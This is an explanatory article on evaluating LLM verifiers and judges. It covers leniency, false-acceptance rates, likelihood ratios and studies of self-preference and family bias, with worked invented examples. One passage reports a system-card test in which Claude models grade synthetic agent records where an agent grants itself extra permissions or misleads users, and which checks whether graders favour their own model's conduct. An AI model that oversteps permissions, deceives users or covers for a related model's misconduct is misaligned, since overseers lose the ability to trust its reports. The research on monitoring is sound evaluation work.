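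Some papers report which kind of mistake is more common. In *SLMJury* (2026), roughly 60–65% of the three best small models' mistakes were accepting wrong answers. This suggests leniency, but the percentage also depends on how many of the answers being checked are wrong. For the lenient verifier, it would be 57% if 80 of 1,000 steps were wrong and 91% if 400 were.

### What an acceptance is worth

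People who rely on a verifier usually want to know how likely an accepted step is to be wrong. The lenient verifier accepts 934 steps, of which 60 (6.4%) are wrong. Without any check, 8% of steps would be wrong. With a TNR of 90%, 8 of 882 accepted steps (0.9%) would be wrong.

Odds make it easier to see where the difference comes from. Before the check, there are 920 correct steps for 80 wrong ones, which is odds of 11.5 to 1. An acceptance multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*,

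TPR ÷ (1 − TNR).

This ratio is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct steps divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For the lenient verifier it is 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or 1.27, and the odds rise to 14.6 to 1. For the good verifier it is 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5, and the odds rise to 109 to 1. A verifier that accepts every step has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. On Hard2Verify's steps, the ratio was 4.4 for GPT-5 and 1.1 for GPT-4.1.

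The formula also shows that nearly all the lenient verifier's possible gain would come from a higher TNR. Raising its TPR from 95% to 100% would lower the share of wrong steps among the accepted ones only from 6.4% to 6.1%.

The likelihood ratio applies whatever share of the steps is wrong, as long as the two rates stay the same. If 40% of the steps are wrong, the odds that a step is correct start at 1.5 to 1. Acceptance raises them to 1.9 to 1, so about a third of the accepted steps are still wrong.

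A lenient verifier's rejections are more informative than its acceptances. Of the 66 steps it rejects, 20 are wrong, so a rejection raises the chance of an error from 8% to 30%. Most rejections are still false alarms, but each is worth rechecking. An acceptance changes the chance of an error very little.

### How lenient 14 models were

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found real verifiers much like the lenient one above. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled almost 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% invalid. Most of the invalid feedback gave incorrect advice, and the rest referred to code that the student hadn't written.

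Most of the models accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A verifier with exactly those rates would have an accuracy of about 91%, slightly worse than the 92% it would get by accepting everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest TNR (53.5%) and the lowest TPR (83.8%) of the 14 models. Its accuracy works out to 81.5%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have discarded the least lenient model. Its balanced accuracy is about 69%, compared with 60.5% for a verifier with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.8. About 4.4% of the feedback it accepted would be invalid, compared with 6.0% for the other verifier.

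This is general leniency rather than favour towards a model's own work, because eight of the 14 verifiers had written none of the feedback used to calculate TPR and TNR. Each model judged feedback from all 14 generators, but Jain and colleagues could calculate these rates only for the six generators with human labels. The prompt may have contributed to the leniency, because it attributed all the feedback to a teaching assistant and its worked example began with valid feedback. The study also covers only one kind of task and models released up to 2025.

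The models tended to miss the same errors. Just over a quarter of the invalid items were missed by all 14 models, and only 2% were caught by all 14. If each model had a TNR of 25% and missed errors independently of the others, fewer than 2% of the invalid items would be missed by all 14. Even with a TNR of 15%, the figure would be about 10%. These shared misses limit how well any voting rule can work, including the one the paper later proposes.

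About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, often because a model failed to reproduce the feedback or its line number in the required format. How a builder counts missing verdicts can change the result considerably. Suppose a tenth of a verifier's verdicts are missing and the rest have a TPR of 95% and a TNR of 25%. Counting every missing verdict as a rejection would raise the TNR to 32.5% and lower the TPR to 85.5%, though the verifier found no more errors. The safest rule is to count a missing verdict the way the finished system will treat it, and to report how many were missing.

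Leniency is common among model verifiers but not universal. Gupta and Joshi cite one verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on the MATH-500 test and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. They cite another, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that second test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been unusually easy to spot.

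### Why a high TNR is not enough

TNR alone is not enough to judge a verifier, because one that rejects everything gets a perfect TNR. Some verifiers come close to doing that.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 4.8, to write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task. The models wrote each program before seeing the solutions it would check. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden test cases across 222 tasks. TNRs ranged from 79.2% to 96.3%, while TPRs ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%.

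Yin and colleagues rank models by J, in percentage points, which puts Kimi K3 (53.4) above Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro (22.8). TNR alone would reverse that order, since Doubao scored 95.4% and Kimi 83.2%, but Doubao's programs accepted only 27.4% of valid solutions, while Kimi's accepted 70.2%. GPT-6-astra came first with a J of 62.1, from a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%.

Programs that rejected every test case for their task produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of all false alarms in the nine models' records that the researchers analysed. One program, written by GPT-6-astra for a banking task, rejected all nine valid solutions because they included a harmless query that was missing from its list of permitted operations. The model had tested the program but never confirmed that it would accept a complete valid solution.

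This is the opposite of the usual failure, probably because the task is different. A model that reads a finished solution can accept it because it misses a flaw, whereas a model that writes a checking program in advance has to anticipate every valid way of doing the task, and the program rejects any that the model missed. A builder who replaces a lenient model with such a program may therefore end up with another useless verifier.

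One safeguard is to set a maximum false-alarm rate before comparing verifiers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) does this for scientific discovery, where valid solutions are so rare that rejecting every candidate can give high accuracy. Its goal is the highest TNR among verifiers that wrongly reject no more than a set share of valid solutions. A limit of 5% rules out a verifier that rejects everything, but the lenient and good verifiers in the first table both qualify, so their TNRs of 25% and 90% can be compared directly.

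### False alarms add up over a solution

A verifier with a TPR of 95% on each step can still reject most long, flawless solutions. If it rejects a solution whenever it rejects any step, and its false alarms are independent, a flawless 20-step solution passes with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. To pass 90% of such solutions, the verifier would need a TPR of 99.5% on each step.

In practice, false alarms are not independent. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% of the correct steps on Hard2Verify, where solutions average about nine steps. If false alarms were independent, GPT-5 would have passed about 60% of flawless solutions of that length. The whole-solution scores that Pandit and colleagues report imply that it passed 36 of the 42 flawless ones, or 86%. False alarms probably cluster in a few solutions, and flawless solutions may also be shorter or clearer than the rest. The 36% figure therefore illustrates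 the risk but doesn't predict the actual rate, so a builder should measure the TPR on whole solutions directly.

Scoring whole solutions can inflate the TNR. If a 20-step solution has one wrong step and the verifier's judgments are independent, the lenient verifier accepts all 20 steps with probability 0.95^19 × 0.75, or 28%. Its TNR on such solutions is therefore 72%, although it catches only 25% of wrong steps. An acceptance is no stronger evidence that a solution is correct than before, because the likelihood ratio is still 1.27 (36% ÷ 28%). In about two thirds of the rejections, the verifier has accepted the wrong step and flagged only correct ones.

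### Rejections for the wrong reason

A verifier can also reject a single wrong step or answer without finding the error, and the TNR counts this as a success.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines the reasoning behind such verdicts. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one decided whether each answer was correct. Depending on the format, the weaker model saw only the answer or also saw arguments from the solver or a critic. Claude Opus then reviewed a sample of the verdicts. When Qwen3-4B checked code by Qwen3.5-35B, the weakest pairing, Claude Opus described 30–75% of its true rejections as "lucky", depending on the format, meaning that Qwen3-4B had rejected a wrong program without doing the work that would justify the rejection.

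Judging by the study's error counts, Qwen3-4B rejected about 57% of wrong programs in the full debate format. If 30–75% of those rejections were lucky, it rejected only about 14–40% of wrong programs for a good reason. Qwen3.5-35B, a stronger verifier in the same study, did its own checking in 94–99% of its correct verdicts on code.

The exact shares are uncertain because the samples were small and the reviewer was a single model whose verdicts no human had checked. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on large differences between models and formats, which a constant bias in the reviewer would not explain.

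One of their transcripts shows how such luck can arise. Qwen3.5-35B rejected a correct program for supposedly overwriting the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented that. The rejection counted as a false alarm. If the program had contained an unrelated error, rejecting it for the same imaginary bug would have counted as a catch.

Lucky rejections matter most when the generator uses the verifier's comments to revise its work. If the verifier rejects 144 × 5 = 740 in the library bill with the comment that there should be five branches, the generator may change the number of branches and keep the 740.

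J roughly corrects for luck. The lenient verifier rejects 5% of correct steps without good reason. If it rejects wrong steps without good reason equally often, about 5 points of its 25% TNR are luck, and subtracting them leaves a J of 20%. This correction is too small if the verifier objects without good reason more often to wrong steps than to correct ones, for instance because wrong steps tend to occur in harder passages.

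Where experts have recorded what is wrong with each step, a builder can compare the verifier's reasons with theirs and report two TNRs, one that counts every rejection and one that counts only rejections made for the right reason. A test that takes less work pairs each wrong step with a corrected version and counts a catch only if the verifier rejects the first and accepts the second. For the library bill, it must reject 144 × 5 = 740 and accept 144 × 5 = 720. A verifier that rejects steps at random can have any TNR, but on average it gets at most a quarter of these pairs right.

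## Separate favour to oneself from ordinary mistakes

A model that accepts 75% of its own wrong steps is a poor verifier, but that rate alone doesn't show that it favours itself. It may accept other models' wrong steps just as often, or the steps may come from questions that are hard for any verifier. Similarly, a model that compares pairs of answers and keeps choosing its own may have written better answers.

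To show that a model favours its own answers, researchers need to control for each of these explanations. In pairwise comparisons, most of the apparent effect goes away once they do. When a verifier checks one answer at a time, the most carefully controlled study still finds a large effect.

### Rule out better answers

Raw comparisons can mislead even with recent models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored their own outputs and those of others. GPT-5.5 gave its own outputs an average of 5.78 and the others 4.92, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave its own 4.01 and the others 3.50. Grok 4.3 scored its own lower, at 3.68 compared with 4.35 for the others. These gaps mix bias with real differences in quality, and the study reports that the apparent self-preference disappears when controls are applied.

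Answer quality is easiest to control for when there is an answer key. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions about facts (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). Eleven open-weight judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents, which ranged from very small models to GPT-4o. The judges saw every pair in both orders, without model names. If a judge picked a different winner each time, the pair counted as a tie.

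The two main measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer is right:

- The *legitimate self-preference ratio* is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the right one.
- The *harmful self-preference propensity* is the share of pairs with a wrong answer from the judge in which it voted for that answer anyway.

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer 86% of the time. Yet 96.6% of its votes for itself there were legitimate, and the share for a Llama model of similar size was 95.2%. Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. An invented set of 200 pairs gives almost the same percentages:

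| | Own answer right | Own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 192 | 8 |
| Judge prefers its own answer | 188 | 7 |

Of the judge's 195 votes for itself, 188 (96.4%) are legitimate. It also prefers its own answer in 7 of the 8 pairs where that answer is wrong, so the harmful rate is 87.5%.

The legitimate ratio is much less reassuring than it sounds, because a judge that picked its own answer every time, without reading either one, would score 192 out of 200, or 96%. Like precision, the ratio depends heavily on how often the model is right. The harmful rate is closer to a false-acceptance rate, so it is the better measure of whether a model can catch its own mistakes.

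Chen and colleagues found that better problem-solvers were also more accurate judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tests. They also preferred their own answers more often, mostly with good reason. Stronger models made fewer errors, but they tended to stand by a larger share of them. This harmful rate rose clearly with ability in mathematics and factual questions, and less so in code. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, it was 73%.

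Essays and everyday advice have no answer key, so for such tasks Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 requests. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one, whichever of the two was shown first. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when two other models had written the equal pair.

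Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three showed no significant bias. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose its own answer in 56.6% of pairs against a baseline of 34.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%. A builder therefore can't assume that a model favours itself.

The individual scores need some caution because the two outside judges differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, twice the threshold for calling two answers equal. The baseline also fails to remove the effect of a judge's taste, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. By definition, it includes every outside pair in both directions, so it equals about half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style the judge likes. A model that both likes and writes long answers will therefore still appear to favour itself.

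### Rule out difficult questions

Even a harmful rate of 86% doesn't prove that a judge favours its own answers, because the rate covers only questions that the judge got wrong. A judge that can't solve a problem may have to guess which answer is right, and it would then pick its own wrong answer about half the time. It may also find a wrong answer convincing for reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

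Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by swapping in another model's wrong answer. First the judge compares its own wrong answer with a right one. Then it compares another model's wrong answer to the same question with the same right one. Write s for the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer, averaged over both orders. The self-preference that remains is the average, over all questions, of

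s(own wrong answer) − s(other model's wrong answer).

If several other models failed the question, the second term is the average over them. On tasks without an answer key, "wrong" means a panel of outside judges, or in one case a single stronger model, rated the answer worse.

Take four questions, starting with the library bill. The right answer there is 170, the judge answered 175, and another model answered 190. These probabilities are made up:

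| Question | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for other model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library bill | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Question 2 | 55% | 60% | −5 |
| Question 3 | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| Question 4 | 65% | 60% | +5 |
| Average | 57.5% | 52.5% | +5 |

Without the control, the judge seems to favour itself in 57.5% of its votes on questions it got wrong, but the control leaves only 5 percentage points that could be due to authorship. The paired t-test that Roytburg and colleagues use gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.13, so four questions are far too few to establish even that difference.

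The researchers repeated the experiments of four earlier papers, including those of Chen and colleagues and of Panickssery and colleagues, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Some of the results look like this, with the middle column worked out from the other two:

| Judge and test | Own wrong answer | Other models' wrong answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
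| Gemma-2-27B, MATH500 | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |

Gemma-2-27B votes for its own wrong answers in mathematics 43% of the time, but it votes for others' wrong answers at almost the same rate. Llama-3.2-3B judges its own wrong answers more strictly than those of others.

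The 54.1% for Qwen2.5-72B is well below the 86% that Chen and colleagues found for the same model and test. Roytburg and colleagues average vote probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues count final verdicts. Weighting also affects the result. Chen and colleagues weight each opponent equally, and doing the same for the six opponents in Roytburg and colleagues' appendix would give about 65%.

#### What the 51% and 89.6% mean

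The paper's abstract misleadingly describes 51% of examples as still statistically significant and as covering 89.6% of the total self-preference. The results table has 54 combinations of judge and dataset, of which 28, or 52%, remain significant, so the 51% refers to combinations, not individual examples.

The 89.6% is the share that the control removes, as the paper's introduction and conclusion correctly state. It is the average relative fall over the 50 combinations outside two sets of news summaries. Some of those falls exceed 100% because the judge voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own. Across the 50 combinations, judges gave their own wrong answers an average of 39% of the vote, about 5 percentage points more than they gave other models' wrong answers.

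The excess varied by task, which the average doesn't show. In mathematics, only 2 of 11 judges kept a significant excess, and the result for Qwen2.5-72B rests on just 20 examples. On MMLU, 7 of 11 did, and the excess in the Qwen2.5 family rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B one. In the four combinations with news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own worse summaries than for other models' worse summaries.

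#### How good is the match?

Some wrong answers are more convincing than others. When a strong model fails a question, its answer may contain one subtle mistake, while a weaker model's answer is obviously wrong. The strong model, acting as judge, would then vote for its own answer more often even if it didn't favour itself. This could explain some of the excess in large models.

Roytburg and colleagues checked this by comparing only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, and separately only answers from models of similar ability. Both checks gave results that were less precise but consistent with the main ones. Leaving out models from the judge's own family also changed little. The matching is still imperfect, because two solutions that reach the same wrong number can differ in how persuasive they are.

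The control can also change which repairs seem to work. Chen and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control and found no consistent benefit from reasoning. For Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500, the excess was 18.4 points with reasoning and −2.8 without it, though the two runs covered different numbers of questions. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate on wrong answers in general without reducing its favour to itself.

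### Rule out a verifier that accepts everything

Favouritism is also hard to identify when a verifier judges one answer at a time. *Play Favorites* (2025) notes that some studies compare a model's scores for its own answers with those of an independent judge, such as a human. If the model's scores are higher, it may be favouring itself or being lenient with everyone.

Testing the verifier on other models' errors separates the two, but only if those errors are equally easy to accept. Suppose verifier A accepts 80% of its own errors and 60% of model B's. A third model, C, can show why:

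| | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 80% accepted | 60% accepted |
| Verifier C, first case | 80% accepted | 60% accepted |
| Verifier C, second case | 60% accepted | 60% accepted |

In the first case, C accepts more of A's errors even though it made neither model's errors, so A's errors are more convincing. In the second case, only A is more lenient with A's errors, which is an own-error effect.

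Jin and colleagues apply this logic to the six vision-language models that accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers to medical questions. Each model judged the wrong answers of all six, including its own, on five datasets, for a total of 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers. Every judgment used the same prompt in a fresh session, and nothing identified the model that wrote the answer.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which the logarithm of the odds of acceptance is the sum of several terms:

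verifier + generator + dataset + own error + variation between questions and answers.

The verifier term measures how lenient a verifier is across all generators, and the generator term measures how easily a model's errors pass across all verifiers. The own-error term applies only when the verifier and generator are the same model, and it captures whatever the other terms don't account for.

#### Reading the odds ratio

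The result for each verifier is an *odds ratio*, the odds that it accepts its own errors divided by the odds that it accepts other models' errors. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection, so a verifier that accepts 60% of other models' errors has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. With the smallest odds ratio in the study, 2.32, its odds for its own errors would be 3.48, so it would accept 78% of them. With the largest, 8.53, the odds would be 12.8, and it would accept 93%.

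The same ratio means a different number of points depending on where the verifier starts:

| Acceptance of others' errors | Own errors, odds ratio 2.32 | Own errors, odds ratio 8.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 68% |
| 60% | 78% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

An odds ratio of 8.53 does not mean that a verifier accepts 8.53 times as many errors. A verifier that already accepts 90% of all errors can't accept many more of its own, however high its odds ratio. Odds ratios from this kind of statistical model also tend to be larger than those calculated directly from overall acceptance rates, because they compare judgments at the level of a single question.

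#### Errors or all answers?

A model might accept its own answers more readily whether they are right or wrong. To find out, Jin and colleagues drew a smaller sample of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, and had all six models judge each one. The last two columns show how many points more often each verifier accepted its own answers than those of others, after adjustment:

| Verifier | Odds ratio, own errors | Own wrong answers | Own correct answers |
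|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | +13.0 | +14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | +36.0 | +10.0 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | +18.1 | +8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | +14.0 | +13.1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | +5.8 | +12.9 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | +18.7 | +4.8 |

On average, the verifiers accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often. Much of the effect is therefore a general tendency to accept their own work. The remaining 7.1 points matter more because they lower Youden's J by the same amount, which means the verifiers were worse at telling right from wrong when the work was their own.

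That last difference is the least certain part of the study, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 12.0 points. The sample contains only 100 of each verifier's own wrong answers, so the intervals for individual verifiers are very wide. None of the six differences between wrong and correct answers is significant when expressed as odds ratios and corrected for multiple tests. There is strong evidence that verifiers accept more of their own errors, but only moderate evidence that this goes beyond accepting more of everything they write.

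The design does not show that the models recognise or prefer their own work either. If a model misreads the same scan twice, that also counts as an own-error effect in the statistical model. Jin and colleagues do not determine the cause, but they list shared blind spots and answer style among the possibilities.

### Step-by-step evidence from audio

The studies so far test judgements of whole answers, while *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find wrong steps in reasoning about sound recordings. Its 23,497 steps come from six models, and 41% are wrong. Two strong models labelled the steps, then people spot-checked those where the labels agreed and reviewed the rest.

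All six generators also served as verifiers, so the researchers could compare each one's score on its own reasoning with its score on the others'. Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B scored higher on their own reasoning, and the other four scored lower. The drop was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, which were also the two best open-weight verifiers overall.

Zhao and colleagues call this self-blindness. It fits Chen and colleagues' finding that strong models are especially likely to stand by their errors. But the comparison doesn't control for how hard each model's errors are to find. The two strongest verifiers are also strong generators, and their mistakes may be subtle enough that any verifier would miss them. That alone would lower their scores on their own reasoning.

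The score, PRMScore, adds to the uncertainty because it combines F1 for correct steps with F1 for wrong ones, so it depends on the share of steps that are wrong. More false alarms could also lower it. Establishing leniency would require the TNR of all six verifiers on all six models' steps, as in the medical study.

### Preference for the model's family

A model may also favour answers from other models in its family, which often share its training data and methods. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured this for four open-weight families. One judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers to 194 requests, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge judged its own answers.

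Subtracting a judge's support for other families from its support for its own is the obvious measure of bias, but it mostly reflected how well each family wrote. Across the four families, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers. Qwen wrote the best answers and looked strongly biased, at 16.0 points, while Yi wrote the worst and looked unbiased, at −0.4.

Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Support here is the share of comparisons that a family's answers win, with ties counted as half:

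| Family of the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Yi's judge is as biased as Qwen's. It preferred other families' answers overall, but it judged Yi's answers more favourably than the other judges did.

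The lift remained when the researchers controlled for quality using human verdicts on 248 pairs, though the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled. More than half of the judges' verdicts reversed when the answers swapped positions. Counting those pairs as ties hides any family preference in them, so the true lift may be larger. Some of the lift seems to come from familiarity, because text from the judges' own family was easier for them to predict.

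Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges also favour models from their own family when grading answers against a list of criteria. Family preference also affects the controls described above. If the "other" models in a test are close relatives of the verifier, the verifier may favour their errors too, which would make the own-error effect look smaller than it is.

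The same principle works for a single model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the outside judges place an answer third on average and the model that wrote it places it second, the difference is 1. Writing good answers doesn't increase the difference, since the outside judges will rank them highly too. General leniency has no effect either, because a judge that ranks answers can't put them all first.

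### Does the model favour work it believes is its own?

A developer can also change only the name on the work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports safety tests of the model, includes such an experiment. The company uses Claude models to review records of other Claude models' behaviour, so favouritism could hide bad conduct.

The graders scored synthetic records of an agent at work. In some records, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another company's model, but a small Claude model that was not among the graders had written them all. Quality, difficulty and general leniency are the same under both labels, so any difference in scores must come from the label.

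Claude Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably higher scores to records it believed were Claude's, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in three of four versions of the test. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and for an earlier version of Mythos Preview it was under 0.1 and not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the larger models don't grade Claude more leniently because of its name, but it doesn't show that they catch their own mistakes. None of the graders had written the records, so a model could pass this test perfectly and still accept most of its own errors because it repeats the same mistake when checking. A label also doesn't test for self-attribution bias, which depends on how the conversation presents the work.

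### How large the remaining effect is

The pairwise and medical results can be put on roughly the same scale. Judges in the study by Roytburg and colleagues voted for their own wrong answers about 5 points more often than for other models' wrong answers. The medical verifiers accepted their own about 18 points more often.

The tasks probably explain much of this difference. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees the right answer next to the wrong one, which may expose the mistake, while a verifier with a single answer has to notice it unaided. The medical study also used small models on images that they often misread, so they had many chances to repeat an error. Its design is closer to a self-check, which usually looks at one answer at a time, but its numbers may not carry over to stronger models or to text. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026.

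A builder can run a small version of the medical study with two verifiers. Let V be the model that will check itself and W an unrelated model. Both judge V's errors and a set of errors by other models, with W's own errors left out. The own-error effect, in points of false acceptance, is then roughly

(V on V's errors − V on others' errors) − (W on V's errors − W on others' errors).

If V accepts 75% of its own errors and 60% of the others', while W accepts 50% and 45% of the same two sets, V's favour to itself is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. Without W, the builder would have estimated 15. Using several unrelated models as W helps, since any one of them may miss the same errors as V.

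Measuring small effects takes a lot of data. At acceptance rates around 70%, measuring V's own gap to within 10 points takes about 160 independent errors of each kind, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 650. Comparing V with W adds uncertainty.

The builder can also compare V's verdicts on its own solutions and another model's when both reach the same wrong final answer. If V accepts both equally often, it is probably repeating a mistake rather than favouring its own work, and hiding the author's name won't help.

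## Find out why the verifier is lenient

A low TNR shows that a verifier passes wrong work, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. When the model approves 144 × 5 = 740 in the library bill, it may have repeated the multiplication error. It may find the line plausible because it resembles what it would write, or favour the line after recognising it as its own. Training may have made it more likely to continue than to go back and revise. It may also have an internal signal that 740 is wrong but still write "correct". Several of these causes can affect the same verifier, so a builder has to estimate how many false acceptances each one explains.

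### The model repeats its mistake

To check 740, the model has to redo the multiplication, and whatever caused the original error may cause it again. If so, the model should reach the same wrong answer when it solves the problem without seeing its earlier answer. If seeing a plausible answer misled it instead, a fresh attempt should often produce a different answer.

Jin and colleagues ran this test on their medical questions. They hid answers known to be wrong and had the same model answer the questions again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it. When models checked and revised their answers over five turns, they corrected only 1.5–5.9% of the answers that were wrong at the start, depending on the dataset.

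The 79.0% is hard to interpret without a baseline. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that guessed at random would repeat half of its errors. On an open-ended question, the same rate would be strong evidence of a repeated mistake. A builder can get a baseline by giving the questions to an unrelated model and counting how often it makes the same errors. If the first model repeats 79% of its errors and the unrelated model also makes 60% of them, many of the questions are misleading.

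Results on code suggest that strong models repeat mistakes too. Pombal and colleagues had judges decide whether programs passed particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs failed, compared with about 2% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed. Part of this gap exists because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot, but a gap remained on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model failed. On those tests, GPT-5 passed its own failures about 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as Qwen3-235B's, with wide margins of error. Misreading the problem would produce this pattern, because GPT-5 would write a program for the wrong task and then check it against the same misreading. The study does not show directly that this happened.

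A model that knows its answer is wrong may still repeat the mistake. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent trick questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Of 256 first attempts, 59 met the rules, which included not copying a published question. The models then explained their failures, wrote themselves advice and tried again. Of 120 failures with a recorded category, 97 (80.8%) recurred in the same category.

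This rate should also be compared with chance. If 80% of all failures were copied questions and the rest were of one other kind, a random second failure would match the first 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The second attempts helped somewhat, raising the share of valid questions from 23% to 44%. The experiment tests repair more than detection, because automatic graders, not the models themselves, identified the failed questions.

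A verifier that can't solve the problem may also guess. Unbiased guessing would accept about half of wrong answers, so it can't by itself explain the 71.0% acceptance rate that Jin and colleagues measured. When the same check is run several times, verdicts that change between runs suggest guessing, while consistent approval suggests a repeated mistake or a standing bias.

Some repeated mistakes are within the model's ability to correct. When a fresh attempt at a medical question gave a different answer, Jin and colleagues had the model reduce the disagreement to one visible detail. A new session then looked for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of false acceptances and 12.1% of correct acceptances. Some of the corrections must be luck, since many correct acceptances were also overturned, but the higher rate for false acceptances shows that a narrower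 question can reveal evidence that the original check missed.

Another of their experiments suggests a cause besides misreading. They replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset and repeated the check. The verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the correct ones. Some of this is reasonable, since similar scans often share an answer, but the verifiers may also be accepting answers partly because they sound plausible.

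### The text is familiar to the model

Plausibility has a measurable counterpart. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and *perplexity* summarises how well it predicted a whole text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually appeared, perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means that the model's average uncertainty per token was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Familiar text has low perplexity, and so does a model's own text, usually, because the model generated it by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

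If familiarity causes self-preference, a judge should favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, and should not favour its own text over other text of equal perplexity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using chatbot answers that people had already compared in pairs. Their result is early and mostly covers models from 2023.

GPT-4 showed the most self-preference of the eight judges. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred GPT-4's answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs in which they preferred the other answer. The perplexity test covered only the six open models because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. When the differences in perplexity were similar, these four chose their own answers about as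 often as other models' answers.

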